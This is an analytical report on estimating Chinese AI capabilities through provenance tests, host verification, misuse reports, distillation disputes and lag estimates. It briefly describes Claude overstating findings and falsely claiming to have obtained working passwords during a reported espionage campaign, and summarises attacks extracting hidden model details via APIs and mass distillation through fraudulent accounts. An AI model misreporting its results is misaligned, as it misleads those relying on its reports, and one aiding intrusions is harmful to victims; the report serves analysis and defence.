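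The researchers built ChatBIT by fine-tuning an early Llama model with 13 billion weights on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. By the time of the Reuters article, Meta had published Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion weights, about 31 times as many. Anyone who judged Meta's capabilities by ChatBIT would have been judging an old, small model that outsiders had adapted to a narrow purpose.

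The researchers claimed that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they did not explain how they had measured this. Even if the claim was true for military questions, it did not show that Llama 13B was nearly as good as GPT-4 in general. It also did not show what the Chinese armed forces could field, since the researchers did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. The case did show that researchers connected to the Chinese military could obtain and adapt an American model, which required only a download and modest skill.

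### Establishing where a model came from

Analysts can allow for modification only if they know which model the third party started from. The original developer often can't tell them because, as Tse and colleagues point out, developers can no longer trace a model's use once they have released its weights.

Cursor did not mention Kimi K2.5 when it launched Composer 2, but a label revealed the model's origin. Within hours, a developer called Fynn found the name "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in an API response, according to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery instead. A label can be wrong or misleading, but Cursor then confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, and so did Moonshot in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026).

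If the third party denies that its model derives from the rival's, analysts who have both sets of weights can compare them. Training starts from random numbers, so the corresponding weights of two independently trained models should be almost uncorrelated. For a block of a million random weights, chance would rarely produce a correlation above 0.003. Fine-tuning usually shifts each weight only slightly, so a derivative's weights remain very similar to those of its base.

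Someone who copies a model can defeat this simple comparison by rearranging the model's internal units together with their connections. The units have no natural order, so every output stays the same, but the weights no longer line up with those of the original.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this property into a statistical test. They shuffle one model's internal units many times and measure its similarity to the other model after each shuffle. If the two models started from independent random weights, the original order should match the other model no better than a shuffled one. With 99 shuffles, the original order would then have only a 1% chance of ranking first among the 100 orders. If it does rank first, the analyst can reject independence with a known risk of error.

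Zhu and colleagues applied their tests to all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and identified every related pair, including pairs with fine-tuned models. An analyst who screens many models needs a strict threshold, because a 1% error rate would produce about two false alarms in 210 unrelated pairs.

The exact error rate depends on assumptions about how the models were built and trained, and a copier can break the test by rearranging the units. For such cases, Zhu and colleagues developed a second test that matches units by how they respond to the same text. It also works when the models have different structures. Meta made a 3-billion-weight Llama model from parts of an 8-billion-weight one, and the test identified which parts. Its error rates held up in experiments but have no mathematical guarantee.

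These tests detect shared weights, so they would classify two models as independent if one had learned from the other's outputs but started from its own random initial weights.

When the weights are not available, analysts can compare outputs. They give the suspected derivative and its supposed base the same pieces of text and count how often both predict the same next word. Competent models agree on many words even when they are unrelated, so analysts also need a set of unrelated models for comparison. If the suspected model is a derivative, it should agree with its supposed base significantly more often than with any of the unrelated models.

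Nikolić and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on more than 600 models in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. Between 90% and 95% of the models it flagged were derivatives, and it found 80–90% of all the derivatives. But the largest models tested had 4 billion weights. Kimi K2.5 has about 260 times as many, and Cursor trained it far more heavily than most people train a derivative.

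How often a positive result is correct also depends on how many of the tested models are derivatives. Suppose a test flags 85% of derivatives and 5% of unrelated models. If only one tested model in 20 is a derivative, slightly more than half of the flagged models will be unrelated. Analysts should therefore have some other reason to suspect a model before they rely on such a result.

### The Pangu dispute

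In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 2.5 14B. The group had calculated how widely the weights in certain components varied in each layer of the two models, and found a correlation of 0.927 between the models' patterns across layers.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had produced Pangu by further training another company's model, and said it had followed the licences for the open-source code it used. Huawei also said it had trained Pangu on its own Ascend processors.

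HonestAGI's correlation of 0.927 is much weaker evidence of copying than the same correlation between the weights themselves would be. HonestAGI reduced billions of weights to one number per layer, the spread of that layer's weights. In many models this spread changes gradually from the first layer to the last, so unrelated models with similar designs could have similar curves. An analyst needs to know how often unrelated pairs exceed 0.9 before treating the result as proof of copying.

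The two models also differ in structure. Pangu Pro MoE divides much of its network into "experts" and uses only some of them for each token, while Qwen 2.5 14B uses all of its weights for every token. Someone could still have built the experts from copies of Qwen's layers. The published correlation alone can't show whether this happened, and a test that matches internal units would be better suited to detecting it.

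Pangu's benchmark scores don't show whether Huawei trained the model from scratch or started with the weights of Alibaba's Qwen. If Huawei trained it from scratch on Ascend processors, the model is evidence that the company can carry out a large training run without Nvidia's chips. If Huawei started with Qwen's weights, Alibaba had already done some of the most demanding work, perhaps on other hardware.

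### Whether a host is running the model it advertises

A company that hosts another maker's model may compress it to save money or set it up incorrectly. Customers can't detect this by checking whether two answers match exactly, because a model's output is usually partly random.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a two-sample problem, in which a statistician asks whether two sets of observations came from the same source. The tester sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several answers from each, and compares them with a formula of this form:

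*difference = average similarity within the host's answers + average similarity within the trusted copy's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets*

If both sets of answers come from the same model, answers from different sets should be as similar as answers from the same set, and the difference should be close to zero. For example, if the average similarity is 0.40 both within each set and between the sets, the difference is zero. If the similarity between the sets falls to 0.30, the difference is 0.20 (0.40 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.30). The tester then calculates how often chance would produce a difference that large if the models were identical.

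Gao and colleagues measured similarity by comparing the answers position by position. With an average of ten answers per prompt, their test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. They applied it to 31 hosted versions of four Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. If all 31 had matched the published weights, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have flagged only one or two.

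This test detects a difference, but it doesn't show whether the altered version is worse. A harmless change of wording could trigger it. It could also miss a real problem, since a host might pass the test on ordinary questions and still fail at agentic work, where one badly formatted tool request can derail the whole task.

In 2025 Moonshot published *K2 Vendor Verifier*, a program that checks how well other companies' hosted versions of Kimi K2 handle agentic work. It sends the same requests to Moonshot's own service and to the other hosts, then checks whether each version calls a tool when it should and formats the call correctly. Moonshot found that some hosts did noticeably worse than its own service. Moonshot competes with these companies for customers, but because the program is public, the hosts could repeat the checks.

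An analyst who tried Kimi K2 through one of the worse hosts would have underestimated Moonshot. The host might not have degraded the model deliberately. Kimi K2.5, like Pangu Pro MoE, sends each token to a few of its experts, and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* notes that tiny numerical differences between two systems can change which experts the model selects. Two honest hosts could therefore give somewhat different answers from the same weights. Testers can allow for this by first running the trusted copy on several kinds of hardware and measuring how much its answers vary.

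For treaties, Scher and Thiergart propose secure-hardware checks that might eventually let a host prove which weights it is running. They expect minimal versions soon, but warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

### Estimating a hidden model's size

An API can also reveal details of a model whose weights nobody outside the company has seen. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* how to measure a model's width through an API. Width is the number of values the model uses to represent its state at each step.

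In its last step, a language model turns these values into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens while the width is only a few thousand, so the scores can't vary freely. If the width is 2,048, any list of scores is a weighted combination of the same 2,048 basic lists. An outsider can find the width by collecting the lists of scores for several thousand different prompts and calculating how many of them are independent of each other.

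The method needs detailed scores, which users could reconstruct through some APIs at the time. Carlini and colleagues found that two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, had widths of 1,024 and 2,048, and recovered the whole last layer of each for less than $20. They also measured the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Companies can block the attack by returning less information about the scores.

Width gives only a rough idea of the total number of weights, because the outsider still doesn't know how many layers the model has. By a common rule of thumb, a conventional model has about 12 × layers × width² weights. At a width of 4,096, that is about 6.4 billion weights for 32 layers and 12.9 billion for 64. The rule fails for mixture-of-experts models, which can have many more weights at the same width.

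Even a model's exact size would be weak evidence of its ability. Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2 both have 1.04 trillion weights and use 32 billion of them for each token, yet Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% on CursorBench and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. Size is more useful for estimating how much memory and computing power a rival needs to run a model.

### Testing the original and the copy side by side

If analysts can run both the base and the derivative, they can measure the effect of modification directly. They should give both models the same tasks, token limits and number of attempts, and test each in both sets of scaffolding. For Composer 2 and SWE-bench Multilingual, three of the four results are available:

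| | Moonshot's set-up | Cursor's scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.0% | 65.1% |
| Composer 2 | not available | 73.7% |

The missing result, Composer 2's score in Moonshot's set-up, would show whether Cursor's improvements carry over to other tools. A score of about 80% would mean Cursor had probably made the model better at programming in general. A score of about 73%, like the original model's, would mean the training had mostly taught it to use Cursor's scaffolding.

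Testers should also include subjects that the third party did not train for, such as mathematics or translation, because the derivative may be worse at them than the original. Running the original many times on each programming task would help show which of the derivative's successes the original was already capable of.

Outsiders can run Kimi K2.5 themselves, but Cursor offers Composer through its own programming software, so they can't easily test it with Moonshot's set-up.

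## Records of who uses a model and for what

The company that hosts a model can read its customers' requests, which outside testers can't. Its logs show what people asked for, which accounts they used and what the model produced. The logs are therefore mainly evidence about users. They also show what the model managed to do for them, but the rival may not have built the model.

### A Chinese group with an American model

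In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, a tool that lets its Claude models write and run programs. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified the affected organisations.

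Anthropic claimed that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work by itself. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, making perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter account.

The human share of the work depends on how it is measured. The full report gives two sample timelines. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes; in the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, people did between 1% and 14% of the work, but they chose every target. Neither timeline includes the hours the operators had spent building the software that directed Claude.

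Anthropic also argues that the speed of the operation proves the model was working autonomously. The first version of its shorter account gave the speed as thousands of requests per second, which the company corrected a day later to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". Nobody could type requests that fast, but an ordinary program can easily send several a second, so the speed doesn't show how much of the sequence the operators had scripted in advance.

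Security specialists outside the company soon questioned the 80–90% figure and complained that they could check very little. The report lists no indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses or file fingerprints that let defenders look for the same intruder in their own records. It also doesn't name the victims or present the evidence for blaming China. Anthropic may have had good reasons for leaving these out, since victims often want privacy and a group that learns how the company recognised it can hide better next time. But outsiders then have to trust a company that benefits if people think its models are powerful and its security team is alert. The report's account of Claude's failures counts in its favour. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

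The attribution to China has become a little less firm. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in it in 2025, but its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) refers to a "suspected" state-sponsored campaign. The newer report also says that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, because AI lets individuals run campaigns that used to require a skilled team. This weakens the attribution if Anthropic based it partly on how professional the 2025 campaign looked, but not if it relied on account or payment records.

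Even if Anthropic was right about everything, the case provides little evidence about Chinese AI, because Chinese operators were using an American model. The successful intrusions set a lower bound on what Claude could do with the operators' scaffolding, and show that the operators could build scaffolding that worked. According to Anthropic, the operators relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools and put their own effort into connecting them, so the campaign is evidence of good organisation more than of new technical methods.

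The Chinese group may have used Claude because no Chinese model was good enough. CAISI's tests from the same month are consistent with this, since DeepSeek's best model was far behind GPT-5 on security exercises. But the group may have chosen Claude for its programming tools, or to hide among many ordinary customers. It may also have been using Chinese models at the same time. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude, so it would not have known.

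### What a provider's logs leave out

Anthropic's 2026 report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Russian-speaking spies ran one of them. Their activity matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russian foreign intelligence. They used Claude in operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components, stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built and who supplied its parts.

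People who examine captured equipment look for much the same information. The thefts are good evidence that these spies wanted to understand the AI in other people's drones, but weak evidence that Russia can't build such a system itself, because an intelligence service may also steal a design to learn how to defeat it.

Anthropic warns that it chose the most notable and novel cases, which "aren't typical misuse." Another of its studies used a broader sample of 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity. Both samples include only users the company caught, so they leave out those who are best at hiding.

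OpenAI and Google publish reports on the misuse of their own models, and each has the same blind spot. A group that divides its work among three American services may look like three minor users. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no trace with any provider. The number of cases in a report therefore depends on much more than how active a country's operators are:

*published cases = operations × share on this platform × chance of detection × chance of publication*

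In this invented example, one country is four times as active as the other but appears half as often in the provider's report:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Operations that use AI | 200 | 50 |
| Share on this platform | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of detection | 25% | 50% |
| Chance of publication | 50% | 50% |
| Published cases | 5 | 10 |

Changes over time can also mislead analysts. As Chinese open-weight models improve, Chinese operators have more reason to leave American services, where providers can watch and ban them. American reports would then contain fewer Chinese cases. Analysts could mistake this for a decline in Chinese activity, when it would be a sign that Chinese models had become good enough to replace American ones.

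Providers' reports are more useful for showing that something is possible than for measuring how common it is. A single well-documented case can establish that a state's operators can use AI in a real intrusion, even if nobody knows how many similar cases went unnoticed.

### Chinese developers as customers

Some of the Chinese users in American companies' usage logs work for AI developers, and their requests are evidence of how those developers build their own models. The requests can reveal distillation, which trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Distillation isn't illegal, and developers openly use it with their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing ones.

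The clearest public examples come from Chinese researchers themselves. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. An April 2025 Alibaba paper described a more systematic process that used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese.

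These papers show that Chinese researchers use the technique, but they describe fairly small projects. Claims of large-scale extraction come mainly from the American side. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three had responded when TechInformed reported the accusation. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that Anthropic later accused Alibaba of extracting about 28 million responses.

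By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million exchanges. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had disrupted efforts by seven Chinese laboratories, the largest of which it linked to Alibaba. The increase since February could mean that Chinese developers were extracting more, but Anthropic had also named more companies by then and may have become better at detecting them.

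Extracting 200 million exchanges could not replace pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which gives a model its general abilities by having it predict huge amounts of text. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 400 billion, less than 3% of a pretraining run of 15 trillion tokens. But it would be an enormous amount of material for post-training, which improves how the model does particular kinds of task, given that the Shanghai researchers used about 10,000 examples.

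Usage logs can't show what users did with the model's answers. Heavy traffic may come from developers who use Claude to write their own software or compare it with their products. Thousands of fraudulent accounts are hard to explain that way, so Anthropic's evidence of unauthorised use is fairly strong if its counts are right. But to prove that a company trained a particular model on the answers, an investigator would need the training data, a witness or a distinctive trace in the model.

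### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the president's science adviser, Kratsios, made the most specific accusation so far. He wrote that the government had information that "Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model", according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Fable is a family of advanced Claude models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) notes that the administration defended open-weight models that same week, accepting that companies may give models away but objecting to how Moonshot had allegedly obtained K3's capabilities.

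Moonshot told China's National Business Daily that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. This doesn't fully answer Kratsios, because a company can improve a model's design and also train it on another model's outputs. China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation is common in both countries, according to the summary in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by Georgetown University's CSET. The ministry is right that distillation is common, but that makes its denial harder to believe, especially since Chinese researchers had described the practice in their own papers.

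The NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) repeated and widened the charge on 8 September in a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) gives the date. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports the allegation that Moonshot used 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3. The agencies described distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement".

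The advisory's claim about the Chinese state was more cautious. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that it described the campaigns as occurring "likely with Chinese government awareness", which falls short of saying that Beijing ordered them. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

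A joint advisory from three agencies doesn't amount to three independent confirmations, and the agencies may have relied on the same logs that Anthropic and OpenAI used for their own accusations. The agencies can also gather intelligence inside China, which a company can't, but readers don't know how much of the advisory came from that intelligence. OpenAI's own claim is narrower than the government's. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI disrupted an effort to extract protected reasoning from its models and linked part of it to "people associated with Moonshot".

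The dates limit what Fable could have contributed to K3. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 in June 2026, almost a year after Moonshot released K2 and about five weeks before K3 came out. If Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers, it could have done so only after most or all of the pretraining. It could have used older American models earlier. Anthropic's September report mentions one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos model, which is consistent with the White House claim.

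People who accept that extraction happened still disagree about how much it mattered. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, saying distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. According to Just Security, the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has said that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories approach American performance with far less computing power.

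The middle position is the best supported. American companies can tell from their logs that developers took a great many answers, but ranking distillation above other causes of K3's performance would require knowing how well K3 would have done without those answers. Moonshot could find out by repeating the post-training without American outputs. Outsiders have only indirect clues. One is K3's weakness at cyberattacks, which The Decoder suggests a filtered American teacher model would help explain. A student model that calls itself Claude would be another weak clue, because the public internet contains plenty of text that Claude wrote.

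Providers might be able to plant better evidence. The advisory recommends that they subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. If a provider recorded its alterations and later found the same oddities in a new Chinese model, it would have strong evidence of where the training data came from. But the practice could also corrupt tests, because a provider might mistake a researcher who sends thousands of questions for a distiller and return worse answers. The researcher would then underestimate the American model and conclude that its Chinese rivals had almost caught up.

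### If the charge is true

Even if Moonshot distilled part of Kimi K3's ability from another developer's model, that ability is real, because anyone who has the weights can use everything Kimi K3 learned and the other developer can't take it back.

In April, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported Kratsios's claim that distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost. A distilled model that has learned mainly to imitate answers to familiar questions may do worse on new ones. V4 Pro's weaker results on held-out tests fit this pattern, but training on public questions could also explain them. A good enough test should reveal any shortfall, so a tester doesn't need to know about the distillation to measure the model correctly.

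The charge matters more to an estimate of what Moonshot could build alone. Suppose, for example, that K3 is six months behind the leading American models and would have been nine months behind without their outputs. The nine-month figure then describes what Moonshot could build if it were cut off from those models. Nobody outside the company can measure that figure directly, and the three-month difference here is invented.

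Distillation also helps a follower more than a leader. The student's developer has to wait until the teacher is available, and by then the teacher's owner may be training something better. A student can still overtake its teacher at tasks such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning can continue after imitation ends. If a Chinese model took a clear lead in a field where no American model could have taught it, that would be strong evidence of independent ability.

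Training on data from another developer's model can make a developer look more efficient than it is. The Next Web reports that, according to the advisory, DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of data obtained through distillation. Analysts who divide a model's ability by its stated cost would credit DeepSeek's engineers with savings that came partly from American spending. Ruan and colleagues suspected that a similar omission explained the apparent efficiency of Microsoft's Phi models.

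The same problem affects comparisons between countries. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that gives the United States about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%, and puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at about seven months. A country with a fifth of its rival's computing power must have some other advantage to stay that close. That advantage could come from better engineering, distillation, or renting computers abroad, which Chinese developers also do.

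American companies' efforts to stop extraction have begun to show how much Chinese developers depend on it. In May, Uren doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026) that the American government's plan would worry Chinese laboratories. By late November, the companies' own safeguards seemed to be having an effect. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Z.ai had not released its next flagship, GLM-5.5, on time partly because these safeguards had become more effective. The safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. Anthropic's logs would show Moonshot's activity falling even though Moonshot was still training on the outputs of American models.

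These accounts rest on unnamed sources. At almost the same time, on 19 November, the United States added a second restriction by requiring licences for large amounts of computing power that foreign data centres provide to Chinese companies. Z.ai's delay had started before then, but one source said the new rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all of its overseas computing. An analyst who sees a late model therefore can't tell from the date alone which restriction caused the delay.

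Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests a way to distinguish the effects of safeguards against distillation from those of limits on remote computing. He told VOA that the safeguards would affect post-training and smaller, intermediate releases first, while the limits would mainly affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. Some developers are also more exposed to the limits than others. Paul Triolo, a consultant, says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers, which use a mixture of Nvidia and domestic hardware. If those other developers also slow down, the loss of training data from American models becomes a more likely cause.

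Z.ai's GLM-5.4, released on 23 November, is an early test of whether the company can still make progress when answers from American models are harder to get. Z.ai built it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If independent testers confirm that, their results would show that Z.ai can still make progress. GLM-5.4 would still have benefited from earlier extraction if the existing model was trained on American models' outputs.

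### Military tenders

Procurement notices, which buyers publish themselves, record a model's use or at least its intended use. Chinese military organisations announce many of their purchases, and have asked for DeepSeek's models by name in some tenders. Such a notice shows that someone in the armed forces had a task in mind, thought a language model could help and was willing to pay for a system that used one.

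Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* (2025), a study by an American intelligence company, finds that China's armed forces have shown interest in using generative AI for intelligence work and have designed systems for it. It says only that they have "likely" bought such AI, and regular use by trained analysts would be even harder to establish from published documents. According to the study, the Chinese military and defence industry have also very likely used foreign companies' models, as the developers of ChatBIT did with Meta's.

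Contract awards are better evidence than tenders, because they show that a supplier was found. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* studied 338 organisations that had won AI-related military contracts. Nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and these had won 764 contracts. An analyst who followed only the large state-owned arms makers would miss much of this activity. But an award doesn't show that the system was delivered, that it worked or that anyone kept using it.

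DeepSeek's open weights make contracts especially hard to interpret. A military unit can download the model without paying or telling anyone, so the absence of a contract doesn't mean the unit isn't using it. When a unit pays, it is presumably paying a contractor for computers, installation and connections to its own data. DeepSeek may not be involved in the deal or know about it.

A Chinese military buyer has obvious reasons to prefer a famous domestic model that runs on its own computers, even if a foreign model scores higher, so the choice of DeepSeek isn't evidence that it is technically the best. Analysts are also least likely to see notices for the most sensitive projects, because of secrecy. Tenders can show which tasks interest the Chinese armed forces, and may reveal a new interest early, but they can't show how well DeepSeek performs those tasks. Estimating what the armed forces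 can field would require evidence of deliveries, training and exercises.

### Downloads and traffic

A download counter records requests for a file, which is a poor measure of how many people use a model. A company whose servers fetch a model every time they restart can add thousands of downloads a year, while a hosting company might download the same model once and serve a million people. Closed models such as GPT-5.5 have no public downloads, so China's share of downloads depends heavily on how many American companies choose to publish their weights. Downloads are therefore weak evidence that one country's models are overtaking another's, though commentators often cite them for this purpose.

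Download counts can also miss people who use a model's derivatives. Programmers who use Cursor's Composer 2 are using a descendant of Kimi K2.5, but they don't add to Moonshot's downloads. If someone publishes a compressed copy of a model under another name, downloads of that copy may not count toward the original.

Traffic is a better measure of actual use, but it has faults too. Some services that pass requests to many models report how many tokens each model handles. If two models complete the same number of tasks, but one writes 1,000 tokens per task and the other writes 600, the first will have 62.5% of the traffic. These counts also cover only the services' own customers, who may be more sensitive to price or keener to experiment than a large company with a direct contract.

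Price alone can explain a large share of adoption. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, told DW that for 98% of customers a difference of 1–2% in knowledge isn't worth paying 10 to 20 times more. If he is right, a cheap model could win most of the market while still being clearly worse than the best one. Customers who need the last few per cent, such as a team looking for an unknown software flaw, would make up very little of the total.

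Usage records can sometimes support a modest lower bound on a model's ability. If programmers keep paying for a model for months, and can see whether its code works, the model is probably good enough for their tasks. Continued use is much better evidence than a surge of downloads in the week of a release, when many people are only trying the model out. A comparison between two similarly priced models would be even better evidence, because customers would be choosing based on quality, speed or habit rather than price.

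Wide adoption may also help a maker improve its models. It brings in revenue and, if the maker hosts the model itself, real requests like those Cursor used to train Composer 2. Moonshot gets neither from someone who downloads Kimi K3 and runs it privately, even though that person raises the model's download count.

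## From tested models to the rival's best

In the autumn of 2026, newspapers variously reported that Chinese AI was 3% behind American AI, four months behind, or as much as nine months behind. All of these figures are based on released models. To judge how good a Chinese developer's best model is, an analyst has to work out what each figure measures and then estimate what developers in both countries have not released.

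### Where the published figures come from

The 3% figure comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, and seems to be based on a single benchmark. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a public ranking of language models, while Anthropic's model scored 83.4. The difference is 2.3 points, or 2.8% of the higher score. Three of the 15 models in the ranking were Chinese.

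Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The trend suggests real progress on LiveBench, though one new model can change the gap substantially in a month.

Caixin Global (2026) reports a gap of 2.7% from the AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, repeats both percentages. It dates Stanford's figure to March but doesn't name the ranking behind it, so readers can't tell whether the two percentages measure the same thing. The article also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who puts the gap at two to three months. That is among the shortest estimates, and he cites no test for it.

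The nine-month lag is a projection rather than a measurement. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* took an earlier estimate of three to six months and suggested that chip controls and safeguards against distillation could stretch it to nine. The article also presents an Epoch AI finding of six to seven months as a gap in general intelligence, but that finding, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers only cyber capabilities.

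The estimate of three to six months came from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. Mozilla calculated a central figure of 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has called Mozilla's report partly advocacy, but the figure is close to one from Epoch AI, which does not campaign for open models.

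Epoch AI has published two estimates that are easy to confuse. The first compares Chinese and American models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, ranging from four to 14. The second estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four months from January to May 2026, regardless of country.

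The table sets these figures beside CAISI's test of V4 Pro, CAISI's later test of GLM-5.2 and the July study by UK AISI.

| Source | Date | Models compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American | ECI | 7 months on average |
| Stanford, in Caixin Global | March 2026 | Best Chinese and best American | Ranking score | 2.7% |
| CAISI | May 2026 | V4 Pro and American models | Nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
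| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | Best open and best closed | ECI | 4 months, or 8 points |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | Several domains | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models | Cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Open and closed | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in Mint | October 2026 | V4.1 Flash and an Anthropic model | LiveBench | 3% |
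| Barry | Autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Artificial Analysis, in Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 | Intelligence Index | 47 against 65 |
| Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | Chinese and Western | Projection | Up to 9 months |

Published estimates may draw on the same data. An earlier survey, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, put the lag of open models at four to eight months, but it took that range from outside data. An analyst who counted it as confirmation of another estimate might be counting the same benchmark scores twice.

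### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because some estimates compare open models with closed ones, while others compare Chinese models with American ones. Epoch AI notes that the two gaps have been similar because nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. A strong open model from an American company would shrink the gap between open and closed models without any progress in China. If China's best model were closed, that gap would make China look weaker than it is.

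Release dates matter too, because companies release models every few weeks or months and two models rarely have the same score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an analyst can match the follower to the nearest leading model above it, the nearest one below it, or a smooth line through all the leading models. The choice can change the estimated lag by months.

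Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 on the ECI. That put it between GPT-5, which was released a little over eight months earlier and scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released five months earlier and scored 153.5. The analyst could use either interval as the lag, depending on which American model they count from. A straight line between the two American models' scores gives a lag of nearly seven months.

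The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes both American scores. To allow for this uncertainty, Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better, and it estimates that open models lag by four months. If it required the open model to have the higher score, the estimate would be six months.

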